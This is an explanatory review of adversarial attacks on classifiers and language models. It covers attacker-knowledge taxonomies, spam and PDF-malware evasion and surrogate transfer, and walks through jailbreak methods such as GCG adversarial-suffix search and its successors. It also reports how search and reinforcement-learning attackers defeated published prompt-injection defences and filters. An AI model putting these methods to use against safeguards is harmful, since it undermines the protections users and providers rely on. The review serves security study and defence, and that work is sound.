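NIST treats what it calls generative AI, which includes language models, separately from classifiers. For generative models it lists four capabilities:

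- Training data control: the attacker can insert or change training examples.
- Query access, as for classifiers.
- Resource control: the attacker can change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, either because the weights are public or because the provider offers fine-tuning through an API.

Query access varies with how much the user can control the output, for example by setting the temperature, and with how much information the answers contain, for example whether they include log-probabilities. Treating access as a matter of degree describes an API that returns token probabilities better than the tuple does. It is also useful to separate control over the model from knowledge of it, because a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API changes weights that they can't see.

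The NIST document gives attacker knowledge only a short paragraph in its part on generative models, and that paragraph mostly refers back to the definitions for classifiers. Those definitions fit open-weight models poorly. NIST includes the training data in white-box knowledge and gives an attacker who knows "the model and its parameters but not the training data" as an example of gray-box. By that definition, almost everyone who attacks an open-weight model is a gray-box attacker. Yet the document's discussion of jailbreaks describes open-weight models as offering "ready white-box access".

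NIST (2026) released a draft of a newer edition on November 9, with comments open until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, in which a model carries out tasks by taking actions, and adds an index of those attacks. It still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

Researchers use "gray-box" even more loosely. Biggio and Roli's gray-box attacker has to estimate the model's parameters, while the attacker in NIST's example has all of them. In an example from Salem and colleagues, the attacker can query the target and knows its public base model. In Park and colleagues, the attacker can read token probabilities.

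The last use differs most from the others because it concerns the feedback an attacker gets rather than which parts of the target the attacker knows. NIST counts attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores as black-box evasion, and Biggio and Roli count them as zero-knowledge attacks. A reader who compared success rates for "gray-box attacks" across these works could be comparing an attacker who has every weight with one who has none.

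The label "gray-box" in Park's study also describes the method, not the person using it. It means that the attack needs only token probabilities. All seven models were open-weight, so anyone who repeated the experiment could read every parameter, whichever attack they chose. The label gives the minimum knowledge and access an attacker needs, while the levels in Biggio and Roli describe everything the attacker knows.

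"White-box" has a similar problem. In the survey by Salem and colleagues, it means direct access to the trained model, including its weights. It can't also include knowledge of the training data, as it does in NIST's definition, because the attackers in that survey are trying to find out what the training data were.

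## Perfect knowledge and open-weight models

For a long time, an attacker who knew every weight of the target was mainly a convenient assumption for researchers. Now anyone who downloads an open-weight model comes close to having that knowledge. The methods for exploiting it go back to work on spam filters and malware detectors, as does the idea that testing with these methods reveals the worst any attacker could do.

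### The spammer's best reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave a spammer the whole filter and computed the cheapest way past it. In their game, the filter's owner gains from sorting mail correctly and loses from mistakes. The spammer gains a fixed amount, 20 units in the experiments, whenever a blocked message gets through, and pays for every change made to it. For a message whose score is above the threshold by some gap, the spammer has to solve this problem:

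minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to (total fall in score) ≥ gap

If the solution with the lowest cost is below 20, the spammer makes the changes and otherwise sends the message unchanged. The problem is hard to solve exactly in general, but the spammer can round the weights to find an approximate solution quickly, with as much precision as they like.

The calculation requires the filter's owner and the spammer to know each other's costs and gains, and the spammer to know the filter's probabilities for every word. Dalvi and colleagues defended this assumption as standard in game theory. They admitted that it was unlikely to hold in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess about the other. The assumption also makes the question answerable, because if the spammer doesn't know the probabilities, the answer depends on the spammer's guesses.

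They tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408.

The researchers then built a second filter that also considers which spam messages the spammer could have altered to produce the one that arrived. It missed 93 messages when the spammer added words, about as many as the first filter had missed without any attack, and 164 when the spammer used synonyms.

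The spammer in this test had complete knowledge only of the first filter, which was no longer in use, and was still computing the best reply to it. The test therefore doesn't show that the defence withstands perfect knowledge. In a longer game, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's outputs after every round. With word-adding, the filter's results alternated between two levels and never settled.

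### Following the gradient

When a filter has one weight per word, the spammer can read off which changes help most. A neural network has no such list, because the effect of changing one feature depends on all the others. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, offered a method that works for both. In its simplest form, the attacker looks for

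x* = the x that minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original malicious sample, g(x) is the classifier's score (higher means more malicious), and d measures how far the altered sample is from the original. The gradient of g lists, for each feature, how fast the score rises as that feature increases. The attacker computes the gradient, changes the sample slightly in the opposite direction, pulls it back if it is now further than d_max from x⁰, and repeats until the score stops falling. For a filter that adds up weights, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every message.

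The attacker aims for the lowest score rather than one just below the threshold, because the designer could lower the threshold slightly and catch samples that barely pass.

The researchers tried this on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one can break the file. Against a classifier that adds up weights, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker who had to train a surrogate on 100 files labeled by the target classifier did only slightly worse than one with the real weights.

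Neural networks seemed much safer because the first attack used a poor search. The networks' score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps on most of the malicious files. The researchers then added a term to the objective that pulls the file towards known harmless files. This gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and evasion succeeded much more often. The networks hadn't changed, and the attacker already had all their weights. A designer who stopped at the first attack would have overestimated the networks' security.

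### What downloaded weights provide

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as full access to a language model's parameters, internal states and gradients. The definition doesn't mention the training data. An attacker who sees only the model's text output may get the same refusal whether an input is hopeless or nearly works. With the logits and internal states, they can tell the two apart, and with gradients they can estimate which changes to the input would help.

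With no provider watching, the attacker can also make as many attempts as their hardware allows. If someone else runs a copy of the model, the attacker needs to send it only the finished attack.

The training data usually stays secret. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. The missing data matters little for evasion when the attacker has the weights, whether the target is a language model or a spam filter.

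Someone who only wants harmful text from their own copy of an open-weight model can retrain it, so white-box search is more useful against products that other companies have built on the same model. Attackers can also try the inputs they find on closed models.

Recent measurements confirm that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on December 3 with an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177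 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cybersecurity skills. Epoch's and Raschka's indexes both measure ability, so they don't show whether open-weight models are easier or harder to jailbreak. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

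### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known white-box attack on language models. GCG searches for an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to a harmful request.

They first had to decide what the search should aim for. Making one particular harmful answer likely is a poor aim, because a request has many possible answers and the model may find others more natural. GCG aims only for a compliant opening, a few words in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. Once a model has begun like this, it tends to carry on. Restating the request matters because a suffix could otherwise make the model agreeable just by changing the subject. If y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the opening, the search looks for the suffix s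 that minimises

L(s) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | request, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers all H tokens. L is low when the model is likely to produce the whole opening.

Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position in the suffix, which replacement tokens would lower L the most. This gives a shortlist.
2. Pick swaps at random from the shortlist and run the model on each one to get the true value of L.
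3. Keep the swap with the lowest L and start again from the new suffix.

The second step would be unnecessary if the gradient were reliable, and it is much more reliable for images. An attacker can darken a pixel very slightly, and the gradient predicts the effect of such small changes well. They can also adjust every pixel at once and correct course as they go. But replacing one token with another is never a tiny change, so the gradient may predict its effect badly. Biggio and colleagues had met a similar difficulty with features that take only whole-number values. They moved to the neighbouring sample that best matched the gradient's direction.

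The number of possible suffixes is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single swaps and about 10⁹⁰ possible versions. GCG tries a few hundred swaps per round. By Nasr and colleagues' figures, a full run takes 256,000 evaluations of the target for one short suffix. An attacker can easily hide that many evaluations by running them on their own computer, but hiding them from a provider that logs requests is much harder.

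In one test, Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open-weight model, produce 100 specified harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded with 88. Three earlier gradient-based methods had the same access to the model, but AutoPrompt succeeded with 25 and the other two with none. AutoPrompt is nearly the same algorithm as GCG and used the same number of evaluations per round. However, in each round it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG considers all positions.

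### Do white-box results bound all attacks?

Biggio and Roli write that tests that assume an attacker with perfect knowledge provide "empirical upper bounds" on how much damage an attack can do. If that is right, a designer who has measured how often white-box attacks succeed can stop worrying about attackers who know less. This argument depends on two premises.

The first is that more knowledge can't hurt. An attacker with the weights can ignore them and do whatever an attacker without them would have done. Write s(a) for the success rate of an attack a, and let W and B be the sets of attacks open to an attacker with the weights and one without. As long as both have the same budget and can make the same changes to the input, W contains everything in B, so

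max s(a) over W ≥ max s(a) over B

This premise holds as long as the weights belong to the system under attack. Dalvi's spammer knew a different filter from the one in use, and someone with a model's weights may not know the system prompt that a company has added.

The second premise is that the attack used in the test is the best one in W. An experiment measures s(a) for only one attack, so it gives a lower bound on the maximum over W. If that attack is not the best one, the measured rate could be below what some attacker in B can achieve.

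The second premise holds for a filter that adds up weights, exactly or as closely as the designer wants, thanks to calculations like Dalvi's. It failed for the PDF classifiers built on neural networks, where the first white-box attack stalled. It fails badly for token search, where the supposed upper bound for Vicuna would have been 0%, 25% or 88%, depending on which of the four methods a designer had chosen in 2023.

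Even a perfect search for suffixes wouldn't fully justify the premise, because GCG only adds text to the end of the request. The most effective input might rewrite the request completely, as people often do when they write jailbreaks by hand. L is also a proxy for what the attacker wants, so a suffix with a slightly higher L may lead to more harmful answers than the one the search keeps.

### Gradients, reinforcement learning, search and people

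If the second premise fails in practice, attackers without gradients should sometimes do as well as attackers with them. The most useful evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Two of the defences target jailbreaks, and the rest target prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

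The team used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker ran GCG with full access to the model.
- The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model that proposed inputs, saw the target's response and a score, and tried again, in 32 sessions of five attempts each. Further training then made its high-scoring proposals more likely. For the two jailbreak defences, the score used the probabilities that the target gave to harmful text, so this attacker needed more than the target's written answers.
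- The search attacker was a language model that rewrote the more promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It received the target's output and a score from 1 to 10 from another model. Against filters, it also saw the filter's own confidence score.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

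The table shows the main results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RPO, an optimised defensive prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, training against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ, training against injections | Reinforcement learning | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign, training against injections | Search | 96% |
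| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | Search | 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, three filters | Search | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard, a filter | Search | 71% |
| MELON, which runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt | Search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked |
| Data Sentinel, which uses a secret test phrase | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

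The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those for MELON are for Llama 3.3 70B.

Nasr and colleagues chose whichever method they expected to work on each defence, so their results don't fully compare the four kinds of attacker. They ran the gradient attack only on RPO, where the attacker with less access did two percentage points better. That difference is too small to rank the methods, but the result shows that an attacker can give up gradients without losing much, at least against this defence. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three kinds.

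MELON gives the clearest evidence that knowledge helps attackers. The search attacker's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when it had the defence's paper and code. Knowing how the system was arranged, it could write instructions that took effect in the normal run but not in the second one. It did not need the model's weights to do this.

People did best of all. In 29 scenarios that both the search attacker and the human competitors tried, the search succeeded in 69%, with 800 queries per scenario. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the best participants sometimes needed as few as 50 queries. The comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run and its results varied a lot between runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still,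 the competitors had no access to weights or gradients, and no description of the defence.

The search attack was less successful against GPT-5 Mini, working in 75% of cases without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. A fixed attack from the benchmark never succeeded against that model. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the search attack's success rate, but didn't test this.

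### Better white-box search in 2026

Later improvements to GCG are further evidence that the original missed a lot. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses. First, when GCG looks for one suffix that works on many harmful requests, it minimises the average of L over all of them, so it can keep optimising for requests that already succeed, because their L never quite reaches zero. Second, it follows a single search path, and the suffix that looks best early on may not lead to the best final one.

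Their method, BOSS, runs several short searches and continues the most promising ones. In choosing which to continue, it gives extra weight to the requests that are still failing. They used 20 requests for the search and a standard set of 200 for the test, with a language model as the judge. These are the success rates on Llama 2 7B, the model whose weights the search used, averaged over three runs:

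| Search method | Alone | With BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG, a later variant | 29.8% | 66.8% |
| GJO, another later variant | 64.3% | 82.7% |

BOSS used the same total number of search steps as GCG and took less time. The attacker had the same knowledge in both columns, so a designer who had treated 43.7% as the worst case would have underestimated it by at least 35 percentage points. I-GCG, designed as an improvement on GCG, did worse than GCG here. Success rates from white-box search seem to depend heavily on the details of the setup.

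*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) departs further from GCG by replacing its noisy gradient estimates with guidance from a diffusion model, which steers the search towards natural text. The paper reports the highest attack success rates among the methods it compares, with inputs that people can read. GCG's suffixes often look like gibberish, and some defences flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. If equally effective attacks exist in ordinary language, these defences catch only some attacks, and searches that produce gibberish have missed a large share of the possible ones.

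Nobody knows the success rate of the best possible input, so we can't tell how much of the gap these methods close. Each new method only raises the lower bound on that rate. A comparison with skilled people on the same targets would at least give a second lower bound, but neither paper includes one in its headline results. Xiao and colleagues also ran their searches on two small models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

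An upper bound requires an argument that covers every possible input. Nasr and colleagues left one group of defences out of their tests for this reason. These systems decide which actions to take before they read any untrusted text, so in most of the chosen scenarios the planted text couldn't change the plan, even if the attacker knew every weight. But such systems can handle only a limited set of tasks, because many tasks require the model to read something before it can decide what to do.

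## Surrogate models and attack transfer in classifiers

An attacker who can't get the target's weights can train another model, run a white-box search for attacks on it, and use those attacks on the target. Researchers tried this on malware detectors and image classifiers between 2013 and 2019 and found that it works surprisingly often, even when the attacker's model is a poor copy of the target.

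### The procedure

A surrogate attack has four steps:

1. Collect inputs similar to the ones the target learned from.
2. Train a surrogate on them.
3. Attack the surrogate, using its weights and gradients.
4. Send the result to the target.

Training a surrogate requires labels. The collected inputs may already have them, as files in a malware archive do, in which case the target receives only the finished attack. Alternatively, the attacker can send the collected inputs to the target and use its outputs as labels.

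Papers often call an attack black-box whether the attacker trains the surrogate on labels from an archive or on the target's answers. The surrogate can learn the task from either source, but from the target's answers it also learns where the target gets the task wrong. Collecting those answers takes queries, which may cost money and which the provider may notice. Neither attack requires recovering the target's exact parameters, which usually takes far more queries.

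### PDFrate and the attacker who doesn't ask

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that detected malicious PDF files. PDFrate measured 202 features of a file, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classified the file, and PDFrate reported the share of trees that labeled it malicious.

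Public documents described 135 of the features. The researchers could change 68 of them by adding content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers skipped, so the malware still worked. They started from 100 malicious files in PDFrate's own training data, nearly all of which scored 100%.

The attacker always knew the 135 features. In some tests the attacker also had the training data, knew the learning algorithm and its settings, or both. An attacker without the training data used 10,000 other PDF files from a virus-scanning service and web searches. An attacker who didn't know the algorithm trained a support vector machine instead of a random forest.

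Šrndić and Laskov used two methods. One copied the feature values of a harmless file, tried this with 30 harmless files and kept the version that the attacker's own model rated least malicious. It brought PDFrate's median score down to 42% when the attacker knew only the features, 37% when the attacker also knew the algorithm, and 28% with the training data as well. The other method followed the surrogate's gradient, with the pull towards harmless files that Biggio and colleagues had used on their PDF classifiers. It reached 34% with the features alone and 29% with the training data. (It can't be used on a random forest, which has no gradient.)

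The 34% is remarkable because the surrogate was so inaccurate. It correctly classified 99.5% of files like the ones it had learned from, but only 61% of PDFrate's training files, half of which were malicious, so guessing would have got 50%. The surrogate may not explain the whole result, since the pull towards harmless files doesn't depend on it.

Lacking the training data also made the attacker overconfident. When the attacker knew the algorithm but not the data, the local random forest gave the finished files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When the attacker also had the training data, the two medians were 29% and 28%.

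The attacker sent PDFrate only finished files, but the researchers had earlier queried it with test files. They used the details it reported about those files to work out how it measured its features.

### Training on the target's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target's answers as labels to train a surrogate model. Their targets were handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and they used only the label each service returned.

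The attackers began with 100 to 150 images, had the target label them and trained a first surrogate on the results. They then made a new image from each one by shifting its pixels in the direction that most affected the surrogate's score for that label. The target labelled the new images, and the attackers retrained the surrogate on the whole collection, which doubled in size every round. This method focused queries on images where the target's label was likely to change, whereas images of random noise had not helped train the surrogate.

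Digits altered using a surrogate that started from 150 standard test digits fooled MetaMind's classifier 84% of the time, although the surrogate recognised only 81% of ordinary digits. When the researchers started from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67%, but 79% of the altered digits still fooled the target. Surrogates trained with 800 queries produced altered digits that fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time. These surrogates used logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixels much as a spam filter adds up words. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model also used logistic regression, which probably explains part of the 96%. The researchers couldn't find out what Google used.

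These were real commercial services, but the researchers had uploaded the training data themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes this point about the Google service, and attacks a different Google service that came already trained on Google's own images. The trackpad digits partly avoid this problem, since they didn't come from the collection that trained the target. Still, few targets have a task as easy to imitate as recognizing digits, which anyone can draw.

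Papernot and colleagues also found a case where attacking through a surrogate worked better than using the target's real weights. They trained a digit classifier on slightly altered images to make it more robust. Attacks that used the classifier's own gradients then succeeded 10% of the time, while attacks that used a surrogate's gradients succeeded 39% of the time. The training had made the target's gradients uninformative near ordinary images without removing the errors further away. The surrogate had no such defence, so its gradients still pointed towards those errors. When the researchers trained the target on more strongly altered images, both attacks succeeded about 1% of the time.

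### Several surrogates at once

Digits are small, simple images with ten possible labels. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) instead studied photographs with 1,000 possible labels and five large networks that anyone could download. It used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly.

They distinguished non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which must produce one label chosen in advance, such as getting a network to label a picture of a pug as a sea lion. A spam filter has only one wrong label it can give a message, so for spam filters the two goals are the same.

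Non-targeted attacks transferred well from a single surrogate, and targeted attacks almost never did. Liu and colleagues then searched for images that fooled four networks at once and tried them on the fifth. For a targeted attack, the search looked for the image x* that maximises

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the chosen label. The idea was that an image which fools several different networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them.

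| Result | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen network gives any wrong label | 61% to 95% | 94% to 100% |
| Unseen network gives the chosen label | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |
| Clarifai gives a label close to the chosen one | 2% | 18% |

The researchers didn't know the training data, model or list of labels behind Clarifai, a commercial service, and they built their surrogates without using any of its answers. They had to judge by eye whether its labels were close to the chosen ones. Many of the targeted images that didn't get the chosen label were still misclassified. Of the targeted images made with four surrogates, 76% got labels that had nothing to do with the photograph.

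Whether an attack transferred depended heavily on the size of the change. The successful images differed from the originals by an average of 17 to 31 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. When the researchers changed images by only 1 to 2, the attacks still fooled the surrogate every time, but other networks classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. Distortion alone doesn't explain the successes, because every network still classified at least 66% of the photographs correctly after the researchers added random noise of about the same size as the single-surrogate attacks.

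Liu and colleagues found a possible reason why attacks seeking any wrong label transfer much better than attacks seeking a specific one. When they mapped the networks' answers around one photograph, the borders of the region with the correct label lined up closely, but further out the networks gave different wrong labels. An attacker can therefore use a surrogate to estimate where the target stops being right, but learns much less about which wrong label it will give.

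Researchers later used several surrogates in the same way to find suffixes for language models. For images, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews and benchmarks the many later methods.

### Why attacks transfer

In their study of why attacks transfer, Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect survives the move to another model. It uses the loss, a number that is higher the more wrong a classifier is about an input. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker changes the input by a small step of length ε in the direction of ĝ. Then

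increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos(ĝ, g)

The length of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, describes how vulnerable the target is. If it is large, even a small change has a big effect, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine is the gradient alignment:

cos(ĝ, g) = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ × ‖g‖)

It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the attack on the surrogate makes things worse for the attacker on the target.

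Suppose that two filters add up two features. The surrogate's weights are (1, 0) and the target's are (0.8, 0.6). Both lists of weights have length 1, so the cosine is

1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

The surrogate gives the second feature no weight, so the attacker lowers only the first, by 1, which lowers the target's score by 0.8. An attacker who knew the target's weights would lower the two features by 0.8 and 0.6, a step of the same length, and lower the score by 1. Using the surrogate therefore reduces the effect by a fifth. A step of length 1.25 would make up for this, if the attacker can make a larger change. If the target's weights were (8, 6), their cosine with the surrogate's weights would still be 0.8, but the same unit step would lower the score by 8.

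A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker's search may find a weakness that exists only in that surrogate. The loss varies less for simple models, whose training kept them from fitting their data too closely.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, without querying the targets. For each learning algorithm, they compared a simpler version with a more complex one. The simpler version made a better surrogate on average, and the more complex version was easier to attack. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images did almost as well. The same pattern held for Android malware. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's also recovered more of the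 white-box attack's effect, but an attacker can't calculate this alignment without the target's gradient.

Attacks transferred between the networks that Liu and colleagues used, even though the average cosine between the networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04. Under the formula, attacks can transfer at such low cosines if the step is 25 to 100 times as long as the white-box one. The single-surrogate images that transferred had changed 14 to 19 times as much as the ones that fooled only their own surrogate. That is roughly the right order of magnitude, but neither set used the smallest change that would work, and the formula is a straight-line approximation that becomes unreliable over long steps. The matching borders are probably a better explanation for large changes.

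### Which missing knowledge cost the attacker most

Attackers could fairly easily replace both the learning algorithm and the training data. Against PDFrate, knowing the algorithm lowered the median score by 5 points, and also knowing the training data lowered it by another 9. Šrndić and Laskov therefore rank the data above the algorithm, though a few points on 100 files are weak evidence for a ranking.

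Papernot and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect. In one test of nine architectures, the share of altered digits that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%. An exact copy of the target's architecture did best. The three worst surrogates all lacked convolutional layers, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Replacing the standard digits with trackpad drawings had lowered the success rate against MetaMind by only about 6 points, so a badly chosen architecture can reduce transfer more than substitute data does. Larger changes to the images closed most of the gap between architectures.

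None of these experiments tested an attacker who didn't know the features. Šrndić and Laskov call the features the main factor, but all their attackers knew the same two thirds of them. They left out attackers without this knowledge because they knew of no technique for such an attack. Suciu and colleagues later tested missing features in their digit experiment and found the attack very sensitive to missing pixels. They compare this to attacking a self-driving car without knowing its camera's angle. A different architecture or incomplete training data weakened the attack less. On this evidence, missing features weaken an attack the most, although the comparison rests largely on one network and one attack.

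*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) found that retraining a detector on attack files could fail because their feature values had become indistinguishable from those of harmless files. If two files have identical features, any classifier that uses only those features must score them the same. An attacker who knows all the features and can set them to harmless values therefore doesn't need the training data, the algorithm or the weights. The attackers of PDFrate could change only 68 of its 202 features, which may be why the other knowledge still helped them.

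## Suffixes optimized on open-weight models and used on closed ones

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues tried the surrogate attack on commercial chatbots. They ran GCG, their white-box search for suffixes, on open-weight models and sent the suffixes to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The result became famous because the suffixes worked on several of these models, whose weights the attackers had never seen. Researchers have since disagreed about how reliably such suffixes transfer.

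### The results of 2023

The surrogates were Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of chat models that others had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. In each of two runs, GCG searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests and on two sizes of Vicuna at once. A third run added two sizes of Guanaco. The researchers also joined the three suffixes into one long one, then tested all four on 388 new harmful requests.

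| What the attacker sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request, asking for a compliant opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
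| Each of these four suffixes until one works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

When the attacker could try four suffixes, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 86.6% of the requests and Claude 2 to 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also noticed that the Claude website, unlike the API, seemed to filter requests before they reached the model, which may have lowered the figures for Claude.

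The number of tries also matters. No short suffix worked on even half of the requests to any closed model. In the last row, each request gets up to four answers, or up to 32 for PaLM 2, because the researchers drew eight answers from PaLM 2 for every input and counted a success if any was harmful. But repetition alone doesn't explain PaLM 2's 66%, because eight answers to the plain request never included a harmful one.

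An attacker can't easily tell from the surrogates which suffix to send. Joining the suffixes helped a great deal against GPT-3.5, but against GPT-4 the joined suffix did about ten percentage points worse than the best short one, because GPT-4 more often asked what the user meant. In the run with all four surrogates, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then started to fall, while the suffix kept improving on the surrogates. The attackers of PDFrate had the same problem. When they lacked its training data, their own model made them overconfident.

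One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. With the suffix attached, nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded.

These figures are out of date. All five targets date from 2023, and Zou and colleagues told the developers about the attack before publishing it, expecting their examples to stop working.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how well such suffixes transfer to other models. They ran GCG on the same surrogates, made three suffixes for each combination and tried them on 13 open-weight models. Six of these, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation for safety, and the other seven had not. Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning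 from human feedback is one form of it.

The researchers measured how much each of the three suffixes raised the success rate above that of the plain request, and averaged the gains. The average gain was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one of the Starling models. Suffixes transferred to some of the models without preference optimisation, such as MPT-7B, but not to all of them. OpenChat 3.5 also resisted. The test even favoured the attacker, because it used the same 25 requests as the search.

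Preference-optimised models weren't useful as surrogates either. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although the two models differ mainly in size. GCG often failed even on the model whose weights it used. Suffixes made for Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues mostly reported the best of several suffixes, or counted a success if any of them worked, while Meade and colleagues reported the average across suffixes. The average understates the danger from an attacker who can try several suffixes, since only one has to work, but it better predicts what one run of the search will produce. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably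 find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models, but they say such suffixes may exist.

Their finding that preference-optimised models resist even a direct attack is weaker, because it depends on how good the search is. With the weights of Llama 2 7B, Zou and colleagues had found a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests, though they judged success more leniently. In their own tests, Xiao and colleagues later nearly doubled GCG's success rate on the same model just by organising the search better. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reached 100% on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. They combined a handwritten prompt with a random search for a suffix, guided by the probabilities that the target gave to a compliant first word rather than by gradients. These models were therefore far from secure in 2024, but none of this shows that suffixes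 transfer to them, because the search ran on the target itself each time.

Meade and colleagues also found that how often a model refuses plain harmful requests is a poor guide to its resistance to suffixes. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from the chat version. Across five test sets, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of harmful requests without suffixes, and the chat version gave none. But as a group, the models that had learned to refuse by imitating examples were much more vulnerable to suffixes than the preference-optimised ones.

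### An adapter that breaks transfer

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that suffixes can fail to transfer between two versions of the same model. They added an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, to each of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. The adapters had at most about 0.1% as many parameters as the models. Suffixes that worked well on the original models had a success rate of zero on the versions with adapters.

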